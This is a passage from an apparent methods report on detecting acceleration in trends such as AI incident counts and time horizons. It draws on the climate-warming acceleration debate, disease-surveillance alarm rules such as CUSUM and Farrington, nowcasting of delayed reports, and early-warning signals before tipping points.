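In other cases a jump and a change of slope came together. A new superconducting material in 1987 raised the record operating temperature by 140 years' worth of earlier progress, and the rate of improvement then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins a year. A British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress in 1956, after which the record rose by 129 miles an hour each year instead of 16. In both cases the first record showed only the jump, and detecting the new slope required later records.

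### Curves that part after the data end

Smooth curves can be just as hard to tell apart. The next table covers a two-year record and compares an exponential, a hyperbola and an S-curve with a ceiling of 10. At the midpoint of the record, all three curves have a level of 1 and a growth rate of 0.4 a year.

| Curve | First reading | Last reading | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
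| Exponential | 0.67 | 1.49 | 2.23 | 4.95 |
| Hyperbola | 0.71 | 1.67 | 5.00 | infinite after 18 months |
| S-curve | 0.66 | 1.48 | 2.13 | 3.97 |

Within the record, the hyperbola is at most 12 percent above the exponential, and the S-curve is about 1 percent below it. The exponential's growth rate is constant, while in the middle of the record the hyperbola's rises by 0.16 a year and the S-curve's falls by 0.02. With the previous section's noisy monthly data, the standard error of the acceleration after 24 months was 0.21, so all three curves would fit about equally well. This is how METR could describe its time horizons as exponential while Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same data.

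Since the curves diverge after the data end, the natural test is to withhold the latest readings, fit each curve to the earlier ones, and check which best predicts the withheld readings. This also protects against overfitting, because an extra parameter that only fits noise makes predictions worse.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this method to eight candidate shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend and a hyperbola. The researchers start with a short early part of the record, predict everything after it, then add one reading and repeat. They compare the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They also leave out single observations, or blocks of them, to see whether the top-ranked curve changes. For most of their measures, several faster-than-linear curves did about equally well.

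Prediction can't separate every pair of curves. In the table, one more year of data would identify the hyperbola, but the S-curve and the exponential would still differ by only 5 percent. A distant ceiling barely affects the data, so a good record of six-month forecasts is weak evidence that growth will continue for three years.

### Has global warming sped up?

Climate scientists have debated these methods using a much longer series than is available for any AI indicator. Global temperature has risen by roughly 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s, and several recent years have been exceptionally hot. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) tested four temperature records in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, using PELT with a BIC penalty to choose the number of breaks. They found a change in slope around 1970 or somewhat earlier, but none since.

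Beaulieu and colleagues also examined one temperature record from 1970 to 2023. The strongest candidate for a bend was 2012, after which the fitted slope rose by 53 percent, from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade. The t-statistic was 1.53, but it would have needed to reach 2.007 for significance even if the date had been fixed in advance. They simulated 100,000 series with the same noise and no bend, and found that the threshold for a date chosen by searching the data was 3.108. To pass it, the recent slope would have had to be 0.39 °C per decade, an increase of 107 percent.

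With more years of data, a smaller increase can count as significant. For a surge that began in 2010, the measured increase has to be at least 84 percent with data up to 2024, 58 percent with data up to 2030 and 39 percent with data up to 2040. The true increase would have to be larger than these thresholds to be detectable.

The result depends on how the model treats noise. When Beaulieu and colleagues assumed that errors in successive years were independent and allowed jumps in the trend line, the fit showed several breaks after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. But the errors were strongly autocorrelated, so the model fitted runs of warm or cool years as new trends. An extreme level also doesn't establish that the trend has changed. The temperature in 2023 was above the 99th percentile of the values predicted from the existing trend, yet the same data showed no significant change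 in slope.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, used the same change-point test and reached the opposite conclusion. They first estimated how much three natural influences had moved global temperature: El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Each is measured independently. To do this, they drew a smooth curve through the temperatures, used the three influences to explain the departures from it, subtracted the influences' effects and repeated the procedure until the results settled.

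In Foster and Rahmstorf's adjusted data, the test detected a bend in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99 percent confidence in all five records. In the unadjusted data, confidence stayed below 95 percent, even with 2024 included. The two papers' results for the raw temperatures therefore agree. Their conclusions differ because removing known sources of variation reduces the standard error, which raises the t-statistic. If the estimated change had stayed at 0.10 °C per decade, halving the standard error would have raised the t-statistic from 1.53 almost to the threshold. The adjustment also seems to have made the recent slope steeper. For the record that Beaulieu and colleagues examined most closely, Foster and Rahmstorf estimated a slope of 0.34 °C per decade, though with an extra year of data.

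The result then depends on the adjustment. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests treat the correction as exact. Some natural variation remains in the data, and the stated confidence doesn't account for error in estimating the variation that was removed. This matters most for the hot years 2023 and 2024. Foster and Rahmstorf concede that they may not have removed the whole effect of El Niño from those years, and without 2023 and 2024 only two of the five records reach 95 percent confidence.

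Other evidence makes an acceleration more likely. The Science Media Centre published a reaction to the 2024 paper in which one scientist noted that satellite and ocean measurements, which fluctuate less than surface temperature, already show the Earth's heating rate increasing. Scientists also expect some acceleration based on climate models. In the simulations Lenssen examined, the average trend rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, although the ranges for the two periods overlapped. But Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, remained less sure that warming had sped up, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

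The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Foster and Rahmstorf also fitted a parabola to the adjusted data, and this test too rejected a constant slope, with more than 98 percent confidence. But the parabola puts current warming at 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, while the two-segment line puts it at 0.34 to 0.42. They point out that rejecting the straight line doesn't confirm the model that replaces it. Slopes over moving ten-year windows fit the two-segment line better, but Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* reports two other estimates, both 0.27. A bend in the last decade or so now seems more likely than not, but a near doubling of the rate is much less certain.

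Analysts of AI incidents could reduce noise in the same way, but only where someone has measured its source separately. For example, if database editors recorded which entries came from a targeted search, like the one for Kosovo, analysts could remove those entries before testing for a bend. Without that record, they would have to estimate how many entries the search added from the same counts they want to test, and could easily remove a real acceleration along with the noise.

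## Methods from disease surveillance

Health agencies have always worked with counts that are late and incomplete. Many sick people never see a doctor, laboratories take days or weeks to confirm a case, and publicity about one disease leads doctors to test for others. The agencies can't wait for final counts, so they apply a rule to each new count to decide whether to raise an alarm.

### The last seven counts

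The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) as its standard in September 2001. Its basic rule, C1, compares the newest count *y* with the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of the seven counts before it:

C1 = (*y* − *m*) / *s*

*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) uses an alarm threshold of 3. A variant called C2 leaves the two most recent counts out of *m* and *s*, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise the baseline it is compared with. C3 adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 at the last three time points and raises an alarm if the total is above 2.

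These rules need almost no history, which suits a new series, but seven counts give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the counts vary independently around a constant mean and follow a bell curve, C1 exceeds 3 about once in 65 counts. If it were calculated from the true mean and standard deviation, it would exceed 3 only once in 740.

An outbreak also distorts the baseline used to judge later counts. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, applied C1 to weekly German reports of *Salmonella* Newport, a bacterium that causes gastroenteritis. C1 detected a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts, but the high counts then raised its threshold so much that it would have missed a smaller outbreak straight afterward.

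### Trend, season and overdispersion

European health institutes mostly prefer the Farrington method, which uses several years of data. It fits a regression to past weekly counts:

ln μ*ₜ* = α + β*t* + season*ₜ*

where μ*ₜ* is the expected count in week *t*, β is the growth rate and the last term lets the expected count differ between parts of the year. The variance of a count is φμ*ₜ*, so overdispersion (φ above 1) raises the alarm threshold.

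The fitting takes two rounds. After the first, the method looks for past weeks with counts far above the curve, which were probably outbreaks, and gives them less weight in the second. The improved version also leaves out the latest 26 weeks, since an outbreak that has already begun would otherwise pass for normal. It then extends the curve to the current week and calculates an upper limit U, a count that chance alone would rarely exceed. The result is a score,

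X = (*y* − μ) / (U − μ)

and an alarm follows when X is at least 1. Salmon and colleagues attribute the method's popularity mainly to the fact that nobody has to tune it for each disease.

### Adding up small excesses

C1 and the Farrington method judge one count at a time, so they can miss a rate that has risen modestly and stays up. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive counts. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the version for independent events:

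C*ₜ* = max(0, C*ₜ₋₁* + *yₜ* − *k*)

The sum starts at zero, grows when a count is above the reference value *k* and shrinks when it is below, but never becomes negative. An alarm follows when the sum reaches a chosen level. To detect a rise from a rate λ₀ to a rate λ₁, the best reference value is

*k* = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

Suppose a category normally has 2 incidents a month and the analyst wants to know when the rate has doubled to 4. Then *k* is 2/0.693, or about 2.9. A count of *k* would be equally likely under both rates, so a higher count is evidence that the rate has doubled. Rounding *k* to 3 keeps the sums in whole numbers. In the following run, the rate doubles after month 6 and the alarm level is 5.

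| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The alarm comes in month 11, the fifth month at the higher rate. C1 never raises an alarm. It reaches 2.7 in month 9, just short of the threshold, and by month 11 it has fallen to 1.1 because the higher counts have entered its baseline.

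A lower alarm level would have given an earlier warning but also more false alarms. The next table gives exact averages for this example, counting the delay from a sum of zero.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 7 years | 4.2 months |
| 5 | 16 years | 5.2 months |
| 6 | 34 years | 6.2 months |
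| 7 | 75 years | 7.2 months |

Each step up in the CUSUM level adds about one month of delay and more than doubles the time between false alarms. A rule that judges each month separately does much worse. If such a rule raises an alarm at 7 or more incidents, false alarms come every 18 years on average, about as often as with a CUSUM level of 5, but the average delay is 9 months instead of 5.2.

If each category produces a false alarm every 16 years, someone who watches 24 such categories would get one every eight months. The figures also assume that the analyst knows the normal rate. An estimate of 2 a month from one year of data has a standard error of 0.4. If the true rate is 2.4, false alarms at level 5 come every 4 years instead of every 16.

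Heidema and colleagues found this problem throughout their simulations. When they estimated the baseline from past counts and ignored the error in the estimate, false alarms came more often than intended in 40 to 60 percent of cases. Their remedy is to set the alarm level as if the normal rate were at the upper end of its plausible range. They tested it on cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travelers returning from 86 countries, using three years of data as the baseline and monitoring the next seven. The uncorrected rule raised 26 alarms, of which 14 matched documented outbreaks. The corrected rule raised ten, of which nine matched, so it avoided 11 false alarms but missed five outbreaks that the uncorrected rule had found. Narrow categories of AI incidents have counts about as small as these, so analysts monitoring them will face the same tradeoff.

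### How the rules compare

Noufaily and colleagues tested the rules on simulated daily data modelled on the records of Public Health England, then the national health agency. They simulated 16 types of series, which differed in volume, trend, seasonality and weekly pattern, 100 times each. They then added outbreaks of four sizes, each lasting about three weeks, to the final 49 weeks of the series. Besides EARS and Farrington, they tested EARS-NB, which uses a likelihood ratio, and RAMMIE, the agency's own regression for daily data.

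Specificity is the share of days without an outbreak on which a rule stays silent. The last column converts it into false alarms.

| Rule | Specificity | Days with a false alarm, per series and year |
|---|---|---|
| Farrington (improved) | 98.1% | 7 |
| EARS-NB | 96.9% | 11 |
| RAMMIE, with trend | 95.3% | 17 |
| EARS C1 | 92.2% | 28 |
| EARS C2 | 83.4% | 61 |
| EARS C3 | 81.2% | 69 |

The Farrington method also had the highest sensitivity, measured as the share of outbreak days with an alarm, but it was the most likely to miss an outbreak altogether, especially a small one. RAMMIE was the most likely to raise at least one alarm per outbreak, and typically did so two to three days earlier. Noufaily and colleagues think the difference comes from smoothing. They ran the Farrington method on seven-day totals, which dilute the first days of an outbreak but stay high for as long as it lasts.

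The count of false alarms is somewhat too high because it includes alarms during the seasonal outbreaks that the team added to three of the series. Even so, a specificity of 98.1 percent would produce about 230 false alarms a day across the more than 12,000 series that the agency monitored. Its staff therefore treated alarms as reasons to investigate and acted on only a small proportion of them.

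The false alarm rate a user accepts can affect which detection rule is faster. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared EARS with a CUSUM for overdispersed counts, using data from Western Australia. At a false alarm rate of 0.005, the CUSUM generally had the longer median time to detection, but at a stricter rate of 0.001 it had the shorter one. The differences in speed were statistically significant only when the comparison penalized missed outbreaks.

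### From excess to acceleration

All these rules mostly detect an excess over a baseline, and a series that grows steadily will eventually exceed any fixed baseline. At a growth rate of 0.44 a year, roughly that of the AI Incident Database, a category with 2 incidents a month passes 3 within a year. The CUSUM above would soon raise an alarm even though the growth rate had not changed. Noufaily and colleagues found this problem in RAMMIE, whose original version had no trend term. On a simulated series with a growth rate of only about 0.18 a year, the original raised far more false alarms than a version with a trend term.

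EARS can miss an acceleration because its baseline follows the series upward. At 30 incidents a month, steady growth of 0.44 a year gives an average C1 statistic of about 0.7. Doubling the growth rate would raise that only to about 1.2, far below the alarm threshold of 3.

Detecting a change in growth requires a baseline that grows at a constant rate, as it does in the Farrington regression when the trend term β is included. (The original method includes β only if the trend is statistically significant and there are more than three years of data.) With such a baseline, an alarm means that the count is higher than constant growth predicts, which could still be due to a one-time jump in the count rather than a change in its growth rate.

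A CUSUM can look specifically for a bend if the alternative it tests is a growing excess. In the version that Salmon and colleagues describe, the alternative is usually a fixed multiple of the baseline. If the growth rate instead rises by δ at time τ, the expected count is the baseline μ*ₜ* times e raised to the power δ(*t* − τ). For independent events, each month after τ then adds

*yₜ* δ(*t* − τ) − μ*ₜ*(e^(δ(*t* − τ)) − 1)

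to the sum. Since nobody knows τ in advance, the analyst calculates the sum for every possible starting month and uses the largest.

Even this rule needs time to detect acceleration. Suppose constant growth predicts 400 incidents over the next year, and the growth rate rises by 0.2 at the start. That adds about 43 incidents by the end of the year. The random error in a count of 400 is 20, so the excess is only about twice the error, even if the analyst knows the old trend exactly and the incidents don't cluster.

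Another approach is to run the test on growth rates instead of counts. Braca, Gaglione and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support for the Quickest Detection of Critical COVID-19 Phases*, divided each day's smoothed number of new infections by the previous day's and tested whether the average ratio had risen above 1. *Quickest Detection of COVID-19 Pandemic Onset* (2020) describes the test as a form of CUSUM that detects when a mean crosses a set limit. The user doesn't need to know the mean before or after the crossing. In *Quickest Detection and Forecast of Pandemic Outbreaks* (2021), the test re-estimates the noise every day from a sliding window of recent data.

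Braca and colleagues found that the risk of a false alarm falls exponentially with the delay that the user accepts:

R ~ exp(−ωΔ)

where R is the number of false alarms per day and Δ the average delay in days. In the ideal case of a known, constant growth rate, ω is 2(α/σ)², where α is the daily growth and σ the noise in it. With the typical noise of σ = 0.025 and one false alarm every 27 years, growth of 6 percent a day takes about a day to detect and growth of 1 percent about a month. On data from the second COVID-19 wave in 14 countries, the average delay at this risk ranged from about 3 days in the Netherlands to just under 20 in Spain. For Italy, the alarm date was July 18, 2020. The government took severe measures only in early November.

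Those delays are too optimistic for live use because, as Braca and colleagues acknowledge, the smoothing used data from later days, which wouldn't have been available yet. The smoothing also makes successive growth rates more alike, but the test treats them as independent, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than calculated.

For AI incidents, the limit would have to be the existing growth rate, not zero. The small counts are a bigger obstacle. With 30 incidents a month, the random error in month-to-month growth is 0.26, seven times the underlying monthly growth of 0.037. A test that works directly on the counts is better for numbers this small.

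### Growth rate and reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure the pace of an epidemic by the daily growth rate of new infections, *r*, and by the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. New infections rise when R is above 1, which is also when *r* is above 0.

The link between them is the *generation time*, the time from one person's infection to the infections which that person causes. Let *wⱼ* be the share of these infections that occur after *j* days. Today's new infections are then R times a weighted average of past ones, with the *wⱼ* as weights. If infections grow exponentially, the number *j* days ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−*rj*), and so

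R × Σ *wⱼ* e^(−*rj*) = 1

The conversion depends on the whole distribution of generation times. If they follow a gamma distribution, a common lopsided bell curve, with shape *a* and rate *b*, then R = (1 + *r*/*b*)*ᵃ*. In the simplest standard epidemic model, R = 1 + *r*T, where T is the mean generation time. If every generation takes exactly T days, R = e^(*r*T).

These versions can give very different values of R. In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) estimated US growth in March 2020 at 0.275 a day, a doubling time of 2.5 days, and assumed a mean generation time of 6.5 days. With these numbers, the simplest model gives an R of 2.8, while assuming that all generation times are equal gives 6.0. A gamma distribution whose standard deviation is 62 percent of its mean gives 3.9. Pitzer and colleagues used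 another formula and reported 3.45.

For this reason, some epidemiologists prefer the growth rate. Dushoff and Park, in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, argue that researchers have underrated it, since it too has a threshold and can show how hard a disease will be to eliminate. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* adds that growth rates are easier to estimate.

Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, question whether the growth rate is free of assumptions. Daily counts are too noisy to use directly, so the analyst must choose how to smooth them before estimating the growth rate. The formula for R also smooths the counts, using an average weighted by generation times. In practice, they argue, the two methods differ in their smoothing weights, which are arbitrary for the growth rate but based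 on knowledge of the disease for R.

If the assumed generation times are accurate, R is more informative than the growth rate. The growth rate can be calculated from R, and so can the share of transmissions an intervention has to prevent to shrink the epidemic, which is more than 1 − 1/R, or more than half when R is 2. If the assumed generation times are wrong, the directly estimated growth rate is more reliable. Parag and colleagues simulated an Ebola epidemic and analyzed it with a mean generation time that was a third too short. The estimates of R changed noticeably, but the growth rates derived from them hardly did.

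The growth rate carries over to most AI indicators, but generation time and the reproduction number (R) do not, because one AI incident doesn't normally cause the next. The argument about smoothing also carries over, because two analysts who smooth the same record, one over three months and the other over twelve, will report different growth rates.

Parag and colleagues also stress that neither measure replaces the level. An R of 1 means a stable epidemic, but policymakers may find stability unacceptable when infections are high. The two measures can, however, give earlier warning. *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves* reports that in Spain, both anticipated most waves of hospital admissions and deaths in the pandemic's first two years several weeks before the number of cases did.

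### Reports that arrive late

Any of these methods can fail at the end of a series, where the record is least complete. *Nowcasting* estimates the true count for each recent period by dividing the recorded count by the share of that period's events expected to have been reported by now.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, did this for incidents with autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database. They measured the time between each incident and the reports of it, and fitted a log-normal curve, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Its mean is 2.84 and its standard deviation 2.59, in log days. The share reported within *t* days is therefore

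F(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − 2.84) / 2.59)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Half the incidents are on record after 17 days, 59 percent after 30 days, 74 percent after 90 and 88 percent after a year.

The latest month is even less complete than the 30-day figure suggests, because many of its incidents happened only days ago. The table averages the curve over each month.

| Month of the incident | Share on record | Multiply the recorded count by |
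|---|---|---|
| Latest | 44% | 2.3 |
| One month earlier | 64% | 1.6 |
| Two months earlier | 71% | 1.4 |
| Five months earlier | 81% | 1.2 |
| Eleven months earlier | 88% | 1.1 |

The raw series therefore bends down at its end regardless of the true trend. If true incidents grow steadily at 0.44 a year, they rise by about 20 percent over the last five months, but recorded incidents fall by about a third. An acceleration would have to be very large to be visible in the raw counts for those months.

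Nowcasting removes the bias caused by late reports but adds noise. If 10 incidents happened in the latest month, the record will contain 4 or 5 of them on average, but it could easily contain 2 or 7 by chance. Multiplying by 2.3 to correct for the missing reports then gives an estimate anywhere from about 5 to 16. Leaving out the last few months is often safer, although it delays detection by the same amount of time.

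The correction is also only as accurate as the delay curve. Abraham and colleagues corrected the last six months of the vehicle series because 95 percent of the delays they observed were shorter than that. Under their fitted curve, however, only 82 percent of incidents are recorded within six months. Most of the missing reports lie in the curve's long tail, so counts older than six months could be nearly complete or about a fifth too low.

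Different kinds of incidents need different delay curves. For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day, with 97.7 percent of incidents captured within four months. They still multiplied the most recent month's count by up to five, so a single extra report could add five incidents to the estimate.

Delays can also change over time, and Abraham and colleagues call for models that allow for this. If the editors of a database work through their backlog faster than before, more recent incidents will already be on record. A nowcast that still uses the old delay curve will then adjust those counts upward too much and show an acceleration that never happened. The search for Kosovo cases described earlier, by contrast, added incidents from 2025 that no delay curve would have predicted.

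### When the reporting rate changes

The other correction is for events that are never recorded. If the share of events reported stays constant, the measured growth rate is unaffected, but *Challenges in control of COVID-19* notes that changes in testing or in the definition of a case can distort the trend.

The reporting rate varied widely during COVID-19. *Estimating infection fatality risk and ascertainment bias of COVID-19 in Osaka, Japan* compares estimated infections with confirmed cases. Among people aged 60 and over, there were 13.5 infections per confirmed case in the second wave. The ratio was lowest in the third and fourth waves and rose abruptly in the fifth. Comparing the heights of two waves, or calculating a growth rate across the boundary between them, was therefore misleading.

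Pitzer and colleagues simulated how changes in testing affect measures of an epidemic's pace. Their simulated population had one million people, and tests initially detected 10 percent of cases. The estimated reproduction number was correct when that share stayed constant, too high when it rose steadily, and too low when it fell. A sudden change in who qualified for a test distorted the estimate by up to a factor of two, but only temporarily.

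A rise in the share of cases detected distorts the measured growth rate more when the true number is growing slowly. Suppose the share of infections that tests detect doubles over 40 days, which adds 0.017 a day to the growth rate. This hardly matters when infections are growing by 0.275 a day, but it makes a stable epidemic look as if it doubles every 40 days. AI incidents are closer to the second case. If the share of incidents that reach a database rises by 20 percent a year, that adds 0.18 to the annual growth rate, about two-fifths of the recorded 0.44.

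Epidemiologists can partly check whether changes in testing have biased the growth rate, because they often know how many tests were negative. If tests detect a growing share of true cases while the number of people tested per case stays the same, the percentage of tests that come back positive rises. But the percentage also changes when laboratories test more healthy people, which doesn't bias the growth rate. Pitzer and colleagues suggest estimating growth from both the positive cases and the total number of tests, and treating the two results as rough bounds. Between early and mid-March 2020, the US percentage fell from 20–25 percent to around 15 percent. Pitzer and colleagues attributed the fall to greater testing capacity and concluded that their estimate for the country was probably sound. This check can't detect a change in the reporting delay, which distorts the growth rate but leaves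 the percentage about the same.

When a surveillance system doesn't record negative tests, it can be hard to tell whether a rise in reported cases reflects more disease or only more testing. In 2011, a severe outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany led doctors to test more patients for other gut infections, including *Campylobacter*, and reports of *Campylobacter* rose. Salmon and colleagues attribute the rise to a likely increase in testing, with no actual increase in disease. The German system recorded only positive results, so they could not adjust for the number of tests. Instead, they marked the ten weeks of heightened awareness in their regression. This keeps the surge from distorting the baseline but can't show whether some of it came from a real increase in infections.

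AI incident databases are in the same position as the German system. They list the incidents that editors accepted, but a monthly count of the news reports they screened, including those they rejected, would serve the same purpose as the number of tests. If accepted incidents doubled while the number of screened reports stayed the same, the increase would probably not be due to editors searching more, though journalists might still have changed what they cover.

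## Warning signs before a tipping point

The methods described so far detect a change of pace after it has begun. Researchers who study tipping points look for earlier signs. A *tipping point* is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions moves a system abruptly into a different state, as when a lake that has absorbed fertilizer for years suddenly turns murky. The level can stay almost the same until the shift, so it may give no warning. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that the fluctuations around the level change before the shift, and in similar ways in very different systems.

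### Slower recovery, larger fluctuations

A stable system returns to its balance after a small disturbance. Near many kinds of tipping point, the force that pushes it back weakens and the return takes longer, which is called *critical slowing down*. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate it with the equation

dx/dt = c(x − p)(x − q)

where c is positive and q is larger than p. The system is in balance at p, and q is the border beyond which it runs away. A small deviation from p shrinks at the rate c(q − p). If changing conditions move q toward p, recovery slows in proportion, and it stops when the two meet.

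Deliberately disturbing a system to time its recovery is rarely practical, but most systems receive small random shocks anyway. Let y*ₙ* be the deviation from balance at step *n*. Then

y*ₙ₊₁* = a·y*ₙ* + s·e*ₙ*

where a is the share of a deviation that remains one step later, s is the size of the shocks and e*ₙ* is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. As recovery slows, a approaches 1.

Both warning signs follow from this equation. Since each shock is independent of the current deviation, the correlation between one reading and the next, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, is simply a. If the variance V is the same at every step, then V = a²V + s², and so

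V = s² / (1 − a²)

| a | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 s² | 1.15 s |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.26 s² | 2.29 s |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 s² | 7.09 s |

When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance quadruples although the shocks are no larger than before.

Variance can also rise for other reasons. Scheffer and colleagues show a simulated fishery in which heavier harvesting raised the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091. For shocks of constant size, the formula predicts that the standard deviation would rise by about half, but it rose almost sixfold. Most of the increase must therefore have had another cause, such as shocks having a larger effect on the population.

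Before a tipping point, variance rises in the levels of a series but not in its growth rates. The change from one reading to the next has a variance of 2s²/(1 + a), where a is the correlation between successive readings and s² is the variance of the random shocks. This falls from 1.33s² to 1.05s² as a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An analyst who converts a series into growth rates before looking for rising variance will therefore miss the signal.

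### The usual procedure

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the standard procedure on simulated ecological data. The analyst first removes the trend, then calculates the variance and autocorrelation of what remains in a rolling window, often half as long as the record, and tests whether they rise as the window moves forward. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A τ of 1 means an unbroken rise, and a τ of 0.7 means that the later value is higher in 85 percent of pairs.

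How an analyst removes the trend can create a false signal or erase a real one. Suppose the logarithm of a monthly series grows by 0.44 a year and has independent errors of 0.15. If the analyst leaves the trend in, an 18-month window will show an autocorrelation of about 0.5 when the true value is zero. A very flexible trend line follows the slow swings that the analyst wants to measure, so subtracting it removes them.

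*Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of removing the trend from COVID-19 cases in Luxembourg. A moving average and a bell-shaped weighted average left nearly the same fluctuations, with a correlation of 0.95. The third method, ARIMA, predicts each value from earlier ones, and the fluctuations it left had a correlation of only 0.23 with those from the weighted average. The variance rose before Luxembourg's second wave with either the weighted average or ARIMA, but other indicators were less robust. In Austria, the skewness (lopsidedness) of the fluctuations rose with one method and fell with the other.

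The length of the window also matters. In Luxembourg, shorter windows gave a slightly earlier but more erratic signal, while long ones risked including the end of the previous wave. Short windows are also least accurate near a tipping point, when a is high. A variance estimate from 18 readings is about as precise as one from 11 independent readings if a is 0.5, but only two if a is 0.9.

Even a high τ can be due to chance. The ordinary significance test for τ assumes that the windows are independent, but neighboring windows share all but one of their readings, so their values drift up or down together. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, show a simulated stable system whose autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) adds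 a stricter test of whether the indicator itself rises more and more steeply, as theory predicts a true precursor will.

### Missed transitions and false alarms

Boettiger and Hastings also measured how often the signals fail. They took three series: a simulated population under growing stress, a population of water fleas that experimenters were pushing toward a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of the onset of a glaciation. For each, they fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a tipping point, and generated 500 artificial series from each model. They set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of the stable series would trigger it.

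| Series | Readings | Transitions detected by rising variance | Transitions detected by comparing the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

In the two real cases, rising variance was no better than chance as a warning sign. Catching 90 percent of the transitions would have caused false alarms in 81 percent of the stable series for the water fleas and 93 percent for the ice core. The conditions were favorable because the artificial series approached the kind of tipping point that the method assumes. Comparing the models works better because it tests for one specific pattern instead of any increase in variance, but it requires a suitable model.

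The historical evidence for the method has another weakness, because researchers usually chose records they already knew contained a collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population in constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching, and examined the 266 simulations in which the population collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses, more than in the simulations as a whole. A population can only cross the threshold by chance if several shocks in a row push it the same way, which looks like slow recovery. The model-based test found no approaching tipping point in any of the 266 cases.

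Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers choose the system before they know the outcome. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a whole-lake experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish over three years and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the method can work in nature, but the researchers knew the cause of the change and introduced it slowly.

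The evidence from ancient climate is weaker than it once seemed. Earlier studies reported rising variance and autocorrelation before abrupt shifts. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) reanalyzed the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, sudden climate changes during the last ice age, and rejected rising autocorrelation as a warning signal for them.

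*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) concludes that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down, and others slow down without shifting. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never tip.

The choice of variable can also affect whether a warning sign appears. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) studies a model with both a position and a velocity. Near the tipping point, the position's autocorrelation rises even faster than in the simple model, but the velocity's autocorrelation shows no critical slowing down.

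### Epidemics near the threshold

For an infectious disease, the threshold is a reproduction number R of 1. Below it, each imported case starts a chain of infections that eventually dies out, with an average size of 1/(1 − R), or 2 cases when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. As R approaches 1, each imported case therefore affects the case count for longer, and theory predicts that the count's variance and autocorrelation will rise before the epidemic begins.

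Proverbio and colleagues tested this on the return of COVID-19 in ten countries and regions in the summer of 2020. They estimated afterward when R had passed 1, but calculated the indicators in 14-day windows using only data available at the time. They checked whether τ was higher around the crossing than it had been more than 30 days earlier. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen τ from around the crossing exceeds a randomly chosen earlier one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

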